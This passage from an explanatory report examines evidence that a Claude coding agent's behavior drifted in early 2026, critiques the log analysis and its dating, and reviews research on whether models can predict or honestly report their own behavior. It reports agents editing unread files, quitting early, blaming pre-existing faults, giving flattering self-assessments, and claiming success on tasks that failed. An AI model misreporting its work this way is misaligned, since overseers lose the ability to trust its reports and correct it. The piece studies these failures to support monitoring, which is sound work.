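| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of all changes | 4.9% | – | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

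In the good period, the agent usually read the target file and some related ones, searched for other places that used the same code, and then made one precise edit. By mid-March it often edited straight away. Some of these edits put new code between a function and the comment describing it, an easy mistake to make in a file it hasn't read. The broader ratio of all research calls to all changes fell from 8.7 to 2.8, so the agent had not simply replaced file reads with searches.

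An interrupt is when the user presses Escape to stop the agent. Self-corrections are phrases such as "oh wait" and "no wait" in the agent's output. All five counts follow fixed rules, and all five moved in the direction Vanik and Laurenzo complained about.

### How reliable the baseline is

The 6.2% corresponds to 72 unread edits, so the good period contains only about 1,160 edits in total, compared with about 14,400 and 14,900 in the next two periods. Edits made up 7.1% of tool calls in those first two weeks, so the whole baseline comes from roughly 16,000 calls, or 7% of the data.

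That is still enough to rule out chance. A two-proportion test comparing 6.2% of 1,160 edits with 33.7% of 14,900 gives a z of about 19, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. Edits in the same session resemble one another, but this clustering would have to inflate the variance nearly 100-fold to explain the difference.

It is harder to tell whether the baseline was typical. Its weekly ratios of reads to edits were 21.8, 6.3 and 5.2. The fall from 21.8 to 6.3 is about 70%, as large as the headline fall from 6.6 to 2.0, yet the report classes both weeks as good. The first week has only three days of logs, so its figure may be a fluke, but it does show that the ratio can change a lot depending on the work. The weekly ratio never rose above 3.2 from mid-February to the end of the logs, which is stronger evidence of a lasting change.

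Vanik changed how he worked over the same months. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. In early March, encouraged by the results, he moved to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. The new mix of work could explain part of the fall in reads per edit. A commenter on Hacker News raised the same objection to a similar log-reading tool, and added that software projects grow and become harder to modify, so detecting drift "would require static targets and frequent re-attempts".

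The larger operation also used subagents, which the main agent starts for jobs such as research and code review. Subagents made 26% of the March requests. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, a rule that checks each session separately will count the edit as made without reading the file. Subagents may also account for most of the 6,852 session files. The report gives averages of 36 prompts per session before March 8 and 28 afterwards, and at those rates its roughly 18,000 prompts would make only 500 to 650 sessions.

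The good period contained only about 15 interrupts, or 0.9 per 1,000 calls, and the rate depends on the user as well as the agent. After March 8, Vanik stopped running many agents at once and went back to supervising single sessions. Someone watching one session closely has more chances to press Escape than someone running ten, and someone who has lost confidence in an agent will probably stop it sooner. The twelvefold rise is good evidence that Vanik found the agent harder to work with, but it doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the agent.

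The report's API request counts are among its most striking figures, but also among its weakest. They rose about 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. Claude attributed a five- to tenfold increase to the larger operation and a further ten- to fifteenfold increase to failed work and retries. But the report also lists 5,608 prompts for February, and every prompt needs at least one request. Claude credited that month's requests with 191,000 lines of code, yet the recorded output comes to about five tokens (the word fragments in which models write) per line, which leaves almost nothing for reasoning or tool calls. The report marks only January's request log as incomplete, but February's must be incomplete too, so nobody can use it to work out how much computing the agent wasted.

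Another increase is exaggerated because the counts are small. The report says Vanik's own use of the word "simplest" rose by 642%, and interprets this as a user naming the agent's new habit of choosing the easy fix. Its word totals imply that he used the word about 4 times before March 8 and 19 times after.

### The stop hook

The count that looks most like a ready-made alarm came from a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent is about to end its turn. It searches the agent's last message for nearly 50 phrases, such as "should I continue", "good stopping point" and "pre-existing". If it finds one, it keeps the agent from stopping and sends back a correction, for example that sessions are unlimited and the work should continue. The hook fired 173 times between March 8 and March 25 and, according to the report, "zero times before".

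The comparison with zero is misleading because Vanik built the hook in response to the behavior it counted. Claude wrote that the hook had been unnecessary in the good period. If the script wasn't running in early February, it couldn't have fired then, whatever the agent wrote. The report also contains evidence that the behavior was not entirely new. Vanik had to correct the agent for denying responsibility for a fault 6 times before March 8 and 13 times afterwards, a much smaller increase than the hook's 0 to 173.

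He could have got a fairer comparison by running the finished phrase list over the messages saved since January 30. The list would still catch more of the early quitting in the later period, because he had added each phrase after a specific incident. An agent that wrote "I'll leave it there" in February and "good stopping point" in March would appear to have started quitting early, even though only its wording had changed. To avoid this, he could have drawn phrases from both periods and tested them on sessions he hadn't used to choose them.

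The matching rule can also overcount or undercount violations. The phrase "before my changes" would match "I ran the tests before my changes", which describes good practice. Vanik also instructed the agent that no failure was ever pre-existing, because all tests passed in the shared version of the code. If the agent correctly described an old bug, the hook would still count a violation. The hook also fires at most once per turn, so it misses a second attempt to stop right after the first.

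The hook also affected the sessions it was measuring. Each time it fired, it made the agent continue and added a rebuke to the text the agent based its next steps on. This may have made later violations rarer, and it certainly made those sessions different from the February ones. An agent could also stop early without using any of the listed phrases.

The published totals disagree. The five categories of violation add up to 149, not 173. The daily figures add up to 176, which is more than the overall total, even though they supposedly cover only the IREE projects. The daily figures are also very uneven, with none from March 9 to 13 and 43 on March 18. The discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion, but they suggest that nobody checked Claude's arithmetic before publication.

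### Thinking that the logs did not contain

In the report, Claude mainly argued that Anthropic had caused the drop in quality by cutting the amount of reasoning, or thinking, the model did before it acted, and had then hidden the evidence. Until March 4 the logs contained the text of every block of thinking. From March 5 a growing share of blocks was empty, and by March 12 all of them were. More than half were empty on March 8, the date the report gives for the drop in quality.

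Cherny replied that the setting responsible, called redact-thinking, only hid the thinking from users, and that the model still thought with the same budget. He warned that a model analyzing stored transcripts might see no thinking in them and not realize it had taken place. For example, an entry in a Claude Code log from March 16, published on Hugging Face, has an empty thinking field followed by a long coded string called a signature. An analysis that counted the empty field as zero characters of thinking would conclude that thinking fell to zero in the second week of March, when only the logging had changed.

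Claude avoided that exact mistake by counting the 10,725 empty blocks separately and using their signatures to estimate how long the hidden text was. In the 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971. The median estimate was about 2,200 characters up to February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after March 12. The later estimates assume that signatures kept working the same way once the text was hidden, which nobody outside Anthropic could check. But the redaction can't explain the two-thirds fall in length in February, because thinking was still fully visible then.

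It also doesn't affect the counts of reads and edits, because the logs continued to record tool calls. It could only have lowered a count of phrases such as "oh wait", by removing text that might contain them. The one possible exception is a leak that another user reported in the same discussion, in which the agent's thinking had started appearing in its visible output. Self-corrections that used to stay in the thinking would then have shown up in replies.

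The estimates also fit poorly with the claim that shorter thinking caused everything else. The estimated length rose slightly between the first days of March and the weeks after March 12. Yet interrupts were three times as frequent after March 8 as in the preceding weeks, and reads per edit kept falling. Either something else made the agent worse in March, or much of the March change came from how Vanik was using it. In the Hacker News discussion, he wrote that thinking was at about a tenth of its former depth, but by his own estimates it was at about a quarter.

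He also suspected that Anthropic rationed thinking when its servers were busy. Claude compared hours of the day to test this and found that after March 8, thinking was shorter in off-peak hours than in working hours, the opposite of the prediction. It still concluded that thinking depended on load, because the longest hourly median was now 8.8 times the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before. That increase comes entirely from two early-morning hours with 63 blocks between them. Without those hours, the ratio after March 8 is also 2.6.

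Claude ended the report with a first-person note in which it wrote, "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not", and asked for its ability to think to be restored. The quoted statement is a self-report. It may be accurate, but nobody tested it, and Claude wrote it for a user who already believed that its thinking had been cut. Claude based the rest of what it wrote about a decline on the logs, but sometimes went beyond them, as when it claimed that the hook was catching phrases Claude "would never have said in February". Claude also treated the whole history as its own, although the earliest sessions must have used a different model, because the logs begin before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February.

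Fixed rules produced the totals, so Claude was not grading itself. But Claude also interpreted the totals, and its judgment there was less reliable. For example, it called its admissions of poor work "unprompted", but its three examples all begin with "You're right" and came after Vanik had corrected it.

### Anthropic's explanation and the dates

On April 23 Anthropic published its postmortem, which traced the complaints to the three changes already described: lower default reasoning effort (March 4 to April 7), the bug that deleted earlier reasoning (March 26 to April 10), and the instruction to write less (April 16 to 20). Many readers thought the postmortem confirmed the complaints. Willison (2026), in *24th April 2026*, wrote that the complaints were based on real problems and that the harness was at fault, not the models. InfoQ noted that the postmortem didn't verify everything in the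 log analysis, but found that the symptoms closely matched the three causes.

The dates match much less well. The next table shows the weekly ratio of reads to edits alongside the changes that Anthropic and Cherny described.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | Logs begin January 30 |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 decides for itself how long to think (February 9) |
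| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered (March 4); thinking starts to disappear from logs (March 5) |
| March 9 | 2.2 | All thinking hidden (March 12) |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug starts deleting earlier reasoning (March 26) |
| March 30 | 1.6 | Logs end April 1 |

The ratio had dropped to 2.8 more than two weeks before the first change in the postmortem. This drop covered over four-fifths of the difference between the good period's 6.6 and the degraded period's 2.0. The March 26 bug could have affected only the last week of the logs, and the April instruction came after they ended. Of the three changes, only the lower default effort could have contributed to the decline that Vanik recorded during most of March.

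Even that is doubtful, because a default applies only to users who haven't chosen a setting. Vanik said he had set effort to its maximum and turned off adaptive thinking, the feature that lets the model decide how long to think. He didn't say when he chose these settings, so the lower default might have affected him for a while. Another user in the discussion pointed out that the effort setting doesn't apply to subagents. But the estimated length of his thinking shows no clear drop at the start of March, which is consistent with his having overridden the default before it changed.

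Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better. Cherny said that either it or the lower default effort could explain the shorter thinking, but he dated the lower default to March 3, too late to explain a fall in February. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, it said the model often thinks more deeply on hard problems and moves quickly through easier parts of a task. If the model misjudged which parts of Vanik's work were easy, it could have thought less and read fewer files. The launch also replaced one model with another in the middle of the baseline, so part of the decline may be a difference between the two models. The postmortem does not discuss any change from February, and nobody has published a test of this explanation.

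Other users' complaints make it less likely that Vanik's changing workload explains everything. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) found the same complaint on several forums, and Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. But people who have read that a product is getting worse are more likely to notice its failures, and we can't tell from their complaints when the decline started.

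### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the problem

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble telling them apart from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations (standard sets of test tasks) initially reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like general inconsistency.

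Anthropic's tests had shown that the lower effort setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff and later called it the wrong one. The bug was harder to find because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and a separate change to how the product displayed thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions. It passed human and AI code review and several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A log of real sessions would have included idle ones without anyone having to think of testing for them. Willison, for example, had 11 idle sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

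Anthropic tested the instruction to write less for several weeks and saw no sign of harm. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. If an agent normally passes 80% of its test tasks, detecting a fall to 77% with 80% power takes about 2,900 independent runs of each version, so a test with only a few hundred could easily miss it.

### Finding the cause

Vanik's counts show that the agent's recorded behavior in his projects had changed by mid-February and stayed changed until the logs ended. The fall in reads per edit and the rise in edits to unread files are too large and persistent to be chance, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. The counts don't show that Anthropic's changes were responsible, let alone that thinking was the mechanism, because the new model, its adaptive thinking and Vanik's expanding operation all arrived within about a month,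 and logs of ordinary work can't separate their effects.

Anthropic used a different method, ablation, to find the effect of the instruction to write less. Its engineers removed lines from the agent's prompt and ran the same tasks to see how each line affected test results. Vanik could have done something similar by restoring his code to its early February state and giving the agent the same tasks several times with adaptive thinking on and then off. If reads per edit dropped only when it was on, that would be strong evidence that adaptive thinking caused the drop. According to PC Gamer, Laurenzo said the failures could be reproduced with the same prompt, so suitable tasks may already have existed.

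Such a test needs records that still exist. Vanik warned other users that Claude Code deletes session logs after 20 days by default and advised them to raise the limit to a year. Most people who noticed a decline in March would have had no February logs left to compare.

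## How well models predict their own behavior

Someone with no old logs can still ask an agent how it behaves. An answer such as "I run the tests in nine sessions out of ten" gives a rate that anyone with logs for the same weeks can check. An inaccurate answer can still help detect drift if its error is consistent, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms low still shows when its owner gains weight. But the answer has to depend on that particular model's behavior, and the best evidence so far suggests that it hardly does.

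### What people can report

Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments that had changed people's behavior and compared the changes with what those people reported. In one, people who feared snakes looked at slides of snakes while hearing a fake heartbeat they believed was their own. It stayed steady whenever a snake appeared. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had been told the sounds meant nothing, but their answers about how frightened they were of snakes had not changed.

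In most of the experiments, participants' behavior changed but their reports didn't. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the researchers to ask how closely behavior and reports were correlated. Three still had the data, and all three correlations were close to zero. In another experiment, which comes close to a test of drift, writing essays against their own opinions shifted participants' opinions. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and reported no change.

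Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the mental processes behind their behavior. They explain it using general theories about what usually causes such behavior, and they are right when the real cause is also a plausible one. A correct self-report therefore doesn't prove introspection. Similarly, a language model could describe itself correctly based on training text about AI assistants.

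*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputed this, calling the review selective and objecting to one of its main arguments. Nisbett and Wilson had pointed out that outside observers gave much the same explanations as the people in the experiments, and took this as evidence that those people had no special access to their own minds. The critique called this test confounded. One difficulty is that a person with real access and an observer with a good theory will agree whenever the theory is right. Comparing a model's answers about itself with its answers about AI in general raises the same difficulty, so the comparison needs to cover behavior on which the two sets of answers should differ.

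These experiments mostly concern why people act as they do. Drift monitoring depends on how often a behavior occurs, and people can misreport that too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) compared how much people said they used phones, social media and other digital media with what logs recorded. Across 66 comparisons from 44 studies, the correlation was 0.38, so the reports accounted for about 14% of the variation in logged use. Of 49 reported group averages, only three came within 5% of the logged average. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 too low, so no single correction would fix them.

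People know something about their own phone use, but not enough for their reports to replace a log. The 0.38 figure measures whether people who report more use than others actually use their phones more. The main experiment on models tests whether a single model can tell in which situations it does something more often, so 0.38 is not a target for language models.

### Comparing models' answers with their measured rates

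In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine behavioral evaluations on twelve model entries. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run once without reasoning and once with low reasoning.

They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured a rate for each one. In the evaluation of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a condition is an exam subject. The rate is the share of correct answers in that subject that the model abandons when a user insists on a different option. They then asked the model, subject by subject, in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates:

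r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here pᵢ is the predicted rate for condition i, yᵢ is the measured rate, and p̄ and ȳ are the averages over all conditions. A score of 1 means predictions rise and fall exactly in step with behavior, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that gives the same answer for every condition also gets 0. Llama-3.3-70B did this on sycophancy, answering 0% for every subject.

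The correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If a model predicted 10%, 20% and 30% where the true rates were 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every prediction was 40 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar therefore reported the average error separately.

Measured rates are estimates from at most 20 questions per subject, so even a perfect predictor would score below 1. To find the highest expected score, called the noise ceiling, the researchers simulated repeated measurements with the same rates and sample sizes. They calculated how well pairs of simulated measurements agreed, known as the reliability, and used its square root as the ceiling. They dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5, because noise would then outweigh signal. This left 93 of the 108 combinations. In nine of the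 15 they dropped, the model never misbehaved in any test condition, so there were no differences to predict.

Each control predicts a model's behavior without asking the model about itself. The first changes the question to be about "capable AI agents in general". The second averages other models' answers about themselves, and the third averages other models' measured behavior. If a model has special knowledge of itself, its own answers should predict its behavior better than the first two controls do. Blandfort and Pawar chose all settings using one set of conditions, wrote down their main claims, and then scored a separate set of conditions once.

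| What the evaluation measures | Self-report | Self, shown the items | AI in general, shown the items | Other models' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias by an applicant's demographics | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Accuracy on exam questions | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Abandoning correct answers | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
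| Picking wrong answers that earn more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing a customer to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks and similar acts in staged scenarios | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Average | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.53 |

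Models predicting their own behavior from only a description of the situation scored +0.04, which is close to useless. Showing them the exact test items raised this to +0.24. Asking about AI agents in general, with the same items, gave +0.28. The general question did no worse, but its small lead is within the noise. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better still, at +0.35.

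Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers about itself with every other model's behavior. When the models could see the items, their answers matched other models' behavior almost as well as their own (+0.25 versus +0.27).

Models predicted their own behavior somewhat better when they saw their measured rates on other conditions, reaching +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached +0.28 with the same records. The useful information was in the records, and the models that produced them were no better at using them to predict their own behavior.

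The highest average, +0.53, came from the behavior of other models, but this number can mislead. On exam accuracy, models mostly find the same subjects hard, so a model has little to know about itself that isn't true of the others. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation belongs to the individual model as

model-specific share = 1 − (r_others / c)²

where r_others is the correlation with other models' average behavior and c is the noise ceiling. The share is about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.97 for breaking airline policy. An average of other models also can't detect drift in one of them, since it gives the same forecast before and after that model changes.

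The objection to Nisbett and Wilson's observers applies when little of the reliable variation in behavior is model-specific, because even a model with real self-knowledge would then agree with the generic answer. Airline policy should be a better test, but it has only seven conditions, and the models saw only the opening of a long interaction. Demographic bias is the clearest test because about three-quarters of its reliable variation is model-specific, it takes a single reply, and the models saw everything that defined each condition. Predictions on that test scored +0.26 both when the question was about the model itself and when it was about AI in general.

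After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the behavior of other models, answers based on the exact items still added a small correlation of +0.12. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the items well, which would help in predicting any model.

### Answers that flatter the model

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than those for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models could see the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models' estimates for themselves were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the claims they had fixed in advance. The results supported one of those claims, that self-reports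 would be too low on average in every evaluation.

A model's answers about itself can be more flattering than its answers about AI in general without being less accurate. When the behavior was picking wrong answers that score higher, self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while answers about AI in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error was 25 points for questions about the model and 27 for questions about AI in general. Asking about AI in general removes most of the systematic understatement, but it doesn't make a single answer more likely to be close to the truth.

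Much of the shift seems to come from how models interpret the question. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers to "would you" questions were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the question was about a typical AI assistant. Models tend to state a policy when asked what they would do and to estimate a frequency when asked about assistants. The bug-fixing agent's claim that it always runs the tests is one such policy.

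A more precise question about misconduct may produce a less informative answer. When Blandfort and Pawar told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that the behavior in question was choosing a wrong answer for points, its average estimate fell from 75% to zero.

The models might know their true rates and be hiding them. To test this, the researchers borrowed a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects. They gave a model a list of behaviors and asked how many it would engage in, without asking which. They then compared the answers with those for the same list without the sensitive behavior. The difference estimates how often the model would engage in that behavior, without requiring it to admit to it. On four evaluations with the smaller models, these estimates did not correlate with actual behavior. This makes concealment less likely to be the main explanation, although it doesn't rule out a model that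 conceals consistently.

### Larger models and extra training

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that more capable models predict their own behavior better. They compared the frontier entries with the smaller ones on four evaluations where both groups varied enough to score. The frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which does not rule out a modest improvement. Across the twelve entries, more capable models tended to give somewhat better self-reports, but with so few entries this could easily be chance. None of the entries ran with more than a low level of reasoning.

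Training is another possible remedy. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behavior. They studied the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". After training, the models predicted their gaps on new categories of question much better. For Gemma-4-31B, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

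But training also changed the habit. The gap moved by an average of 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.05 in Gemma. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behavior (0.95) than with its new behavior (0.85), so it was partly describing its behavior before training. The researchers conclude the same about Llama, but in their table Llama's predictions match its new behavior (0.93) better than its old behavior (0.74).

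Suppose a company used the March logs to train its coding agent to report how often it runs the tests. The training might change how often the agent runs them, which would immediately make its answer out of date. Retraining on new logs could change the behavior again. The company would have to measure the behavior after each round of training, and that measurement would already give it the number it wanted from the agent.

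The improvements were also narrow, and no training method produced gains across the evaluations as a whole. After training, Llama's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.22. But the average of other models' behavior also predicted Llama's behavior better, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more like them. Only the remaining 0.09 could be self-knowledge.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

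The best evidence on the other side comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of their answer if asked to continue a list of animals. They checked each prediction by running the prompt separately. The models had to make their predictions without writing out any reasoning.

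Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behavior, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy. If one model had been better at the task in general, it should have been more accurate in both comparisons. A shortage of examples doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy in predicting Llama either, because that accuracy leveled off at about 35%, with little gain beyond 10,000 examples.

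In another experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, then changed that behavior by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Although the fine-tuning included no questions about what GPT-4o would do, its predictions afterward matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. A drift monitor based on self-report would need a model to update its predictions in this way when its behavior changes. General knowledge of how AI assistants behave doesn't readily explain the update.

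*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections. One is that the models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection. Before the training, GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.6%, roughly what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. An ordinary deployed model hasn't had such training. The other is that the experiment didn't control for how similar the two models were. GPT-4o might predict Llama badly because the two models work differently, and a closer relative of Llama might predict Llama's behavior as well as Llama does.

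The ability also didn't extend to the behavior that operators care about. Even after training, models couldn't predict the length of their replies or the sentiment of a film review they would write. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would give in when a user questioned an answer. Llama predicted its own sycophancy with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks had no practical use, since anyone can run a prompt to see what a model does with it.

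### Why one prompt and many situations give different answers

These results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's, because predicting one answer and estimating a rate are different tasks. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has a 92% chance of running the tests in every March session and a 62% chance in every June session. If someone asks it, for each session, whether it will run them, the best guess is always "yes", because "yes" is more likely than "no" in both months. Adding up those guesses gives a rate of 100% for both months, so the drift would not show even though each guess was the best possible.

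Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would avoid this problem, if the agent could supply one. Binder and colleagues found some evidence that a trained model can. On the animal lists, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual mix of answers from 23.0 to 8.7, while the gap was 21.3 for another model trained to predict Llama. In Blandfort and Pawar's questions with the exact items, each model also estimated its chances item by item, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Without special training, this method reached only +0.24.

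Training can also improve a model's predictions of its behavior on single prompts without much improving its self-reported rates. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training on four newer models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. Llama's correlation for self-reported rates barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19, and Qwen's rose from +0.13 to +0.20.

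Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". Both steps can happen in one pass through the network, the computation that produces a single token. That would explain why models fail to predict their long replies, which take many passes to write.

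A coding agent has no shortcut for predicting how often it runs the tests. It would have to simulate hundreds of sessions with different bugs and users, and count. Blandfort and Pawar's interpretation is that no single pass through the model represents a rate of this kind, so the model can't read it off. If so, training could only teach the model to memorize a figure, such as "about 90%", which would stay the same when the behavior changed. Researchers could test this directly by looking inside an open model for a signal that predicts its rates. This would show whether the information is missing or the model just doesn't report it.

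### Preferences that predict behavior

Asking what a model prefers may work better than asking how often it does something. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five frontier models to choose between 72 entities, two at a time, and turned the choices into a ranking. They then tested each model's behavior in separate conversations, so it couldn't just be matching the choices it had already stated.

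When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice followed their stated preferences almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences. This link between stated preferences and behavior is far stronger than anything in Blandfort and Pawar's results, and refusing, at least, is a different behavior from stating a preference.

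The link weakened as the behavior moved further from the original question. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. Slama and colleagues detected no effect on harder tasks that required tools, although the experiment was too small to rule out a minor one. A later paper, *Value Leakage* (2026), did find that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation.

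Donation advice is also close to the preference question itself, since a model that picks one charity over another when asked for its favorite will probably recommend the same one. This kind of consistency arises easily. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted about 94% of further choices of the same kind, but according to the paper's title, these preferences did not become incentives. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models appeared more concerned for others when researchers elicited their preferences than when the models played games with payoffs at stake.

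Blandfort and Pawar also point out that such studies lack an outside baseline. If most models favor similar charities, one model's preferences would predict another's advice, and the result would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. For drift monitoring, the results still suggest asking about choices close to the behavior of interest. A change in a model's stated preferences would be a good reason to check its advice, but it would tell us little about how the model codes.

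The reasons models gave for refusing were less reliable than their preferences. Some refused to help with the reading test, saying it would be cheating, but their pattern of refusals suggested that they disliked the entity. Slama and colleagues used a model to classify these reasons and did not test what caused them. Still, this resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people explain their behavior with a plausible cause that may not be the real one.

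### Reports of finished work

The self-report that operators see most often is the agent's message at the end of a job. In tests from 2026, agents often reported success after they had failed, even though such a report should be much easier to get right than a prediction. The work has already happened, most of the evidence is in front of the agent, and the report requires no introspection.

In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents made designs with computer-aided design software and declared themselves done in 153 of 156 attempts, but only 64.1% of those claims were correct. In 22 attempts the failure was silent, meaning the software produced a valid solid object that didn't meet the specification. A user who only checked that the file opened would have missed the failure. In the two setups with a verification step, silent failures fell to 5 and 4 out of 156.

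Several tests examined what agents report after failing. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents controlled robots, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex at the end of 70.9%, often when the agent could see the failure. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed tasks ended with a final report, and in every report the agent claimed to have verified all the requirements. In three of those cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its work, such as a pre-existing fault, which is the same excuse Vanik's stop hook searched for.

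Agents can also lose track of a problem they have identified. In an accounting task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 noticed at step 124 that a bill had the wrong date and planned to fix it. Forty-one steps later, after working through the payment, it had changed its assessment and claimed success, but the task failed verification.

Sometimes the evidence a model relies on is false. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged message that it had succeeded, and stopped without checking the order's status. Across tests with such interventions, four of six text-based agents declared completion at the end of at least 99% of their runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs,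 but 55% and 58% of those runs had also failed.

Agents sometimes report their own failures, and these reports are more reliable than their reports of success. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested three configurations on robot tasks, with 75 attempts each. The best one correctly reported success in 54 of 55 successful attempts and failure in 14 of 20 failed ones. The other two reported only 14 of 38 and 12 of 41 failures. The best configuration wrongly reported failure at most once, so an operator could be fairly sure that a failure it reported was real.

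A monitor that counts success messages will therefore record a real decline as a much smaller one. If an agent claims success in a share a of its successful runs and a share b of its failed runs, then

change in claimed success = (a − b) × change in true success

Suppose an agent claims success after 98% of its successful runs and 70% of its failed ones, which is in the range these tests found. If its true success rate falls from 90% to 60%, the rate it claims falls only from about 95% to 87%. Detecting the decline with 80% power takes about 29 runs from each period if true success is measured, and about 180 if only the claims are used. If the agent claims success every time, no number of claims will reveal the decline. These figures also assume that the agent's reporting habits stay the same. An update that made it more willing to admit failure would look like a drop in performance.

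Feedback on individual steps helps only a little. In another comparison in *RUIBench*, the agent claimed to have finished the task in 87.5% of failed episodes, and telling it which actions had failed lowered that share to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% but didn't increase the number of tasks that succeeded. Each action can work while the task as a whole fails, so somebody has to check the final result. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) recommends using an agent's progress reports to help diagnose problems, but never relying on them alone when trusted records can show the same thing. The bug-fixing agent's session log is such a record.

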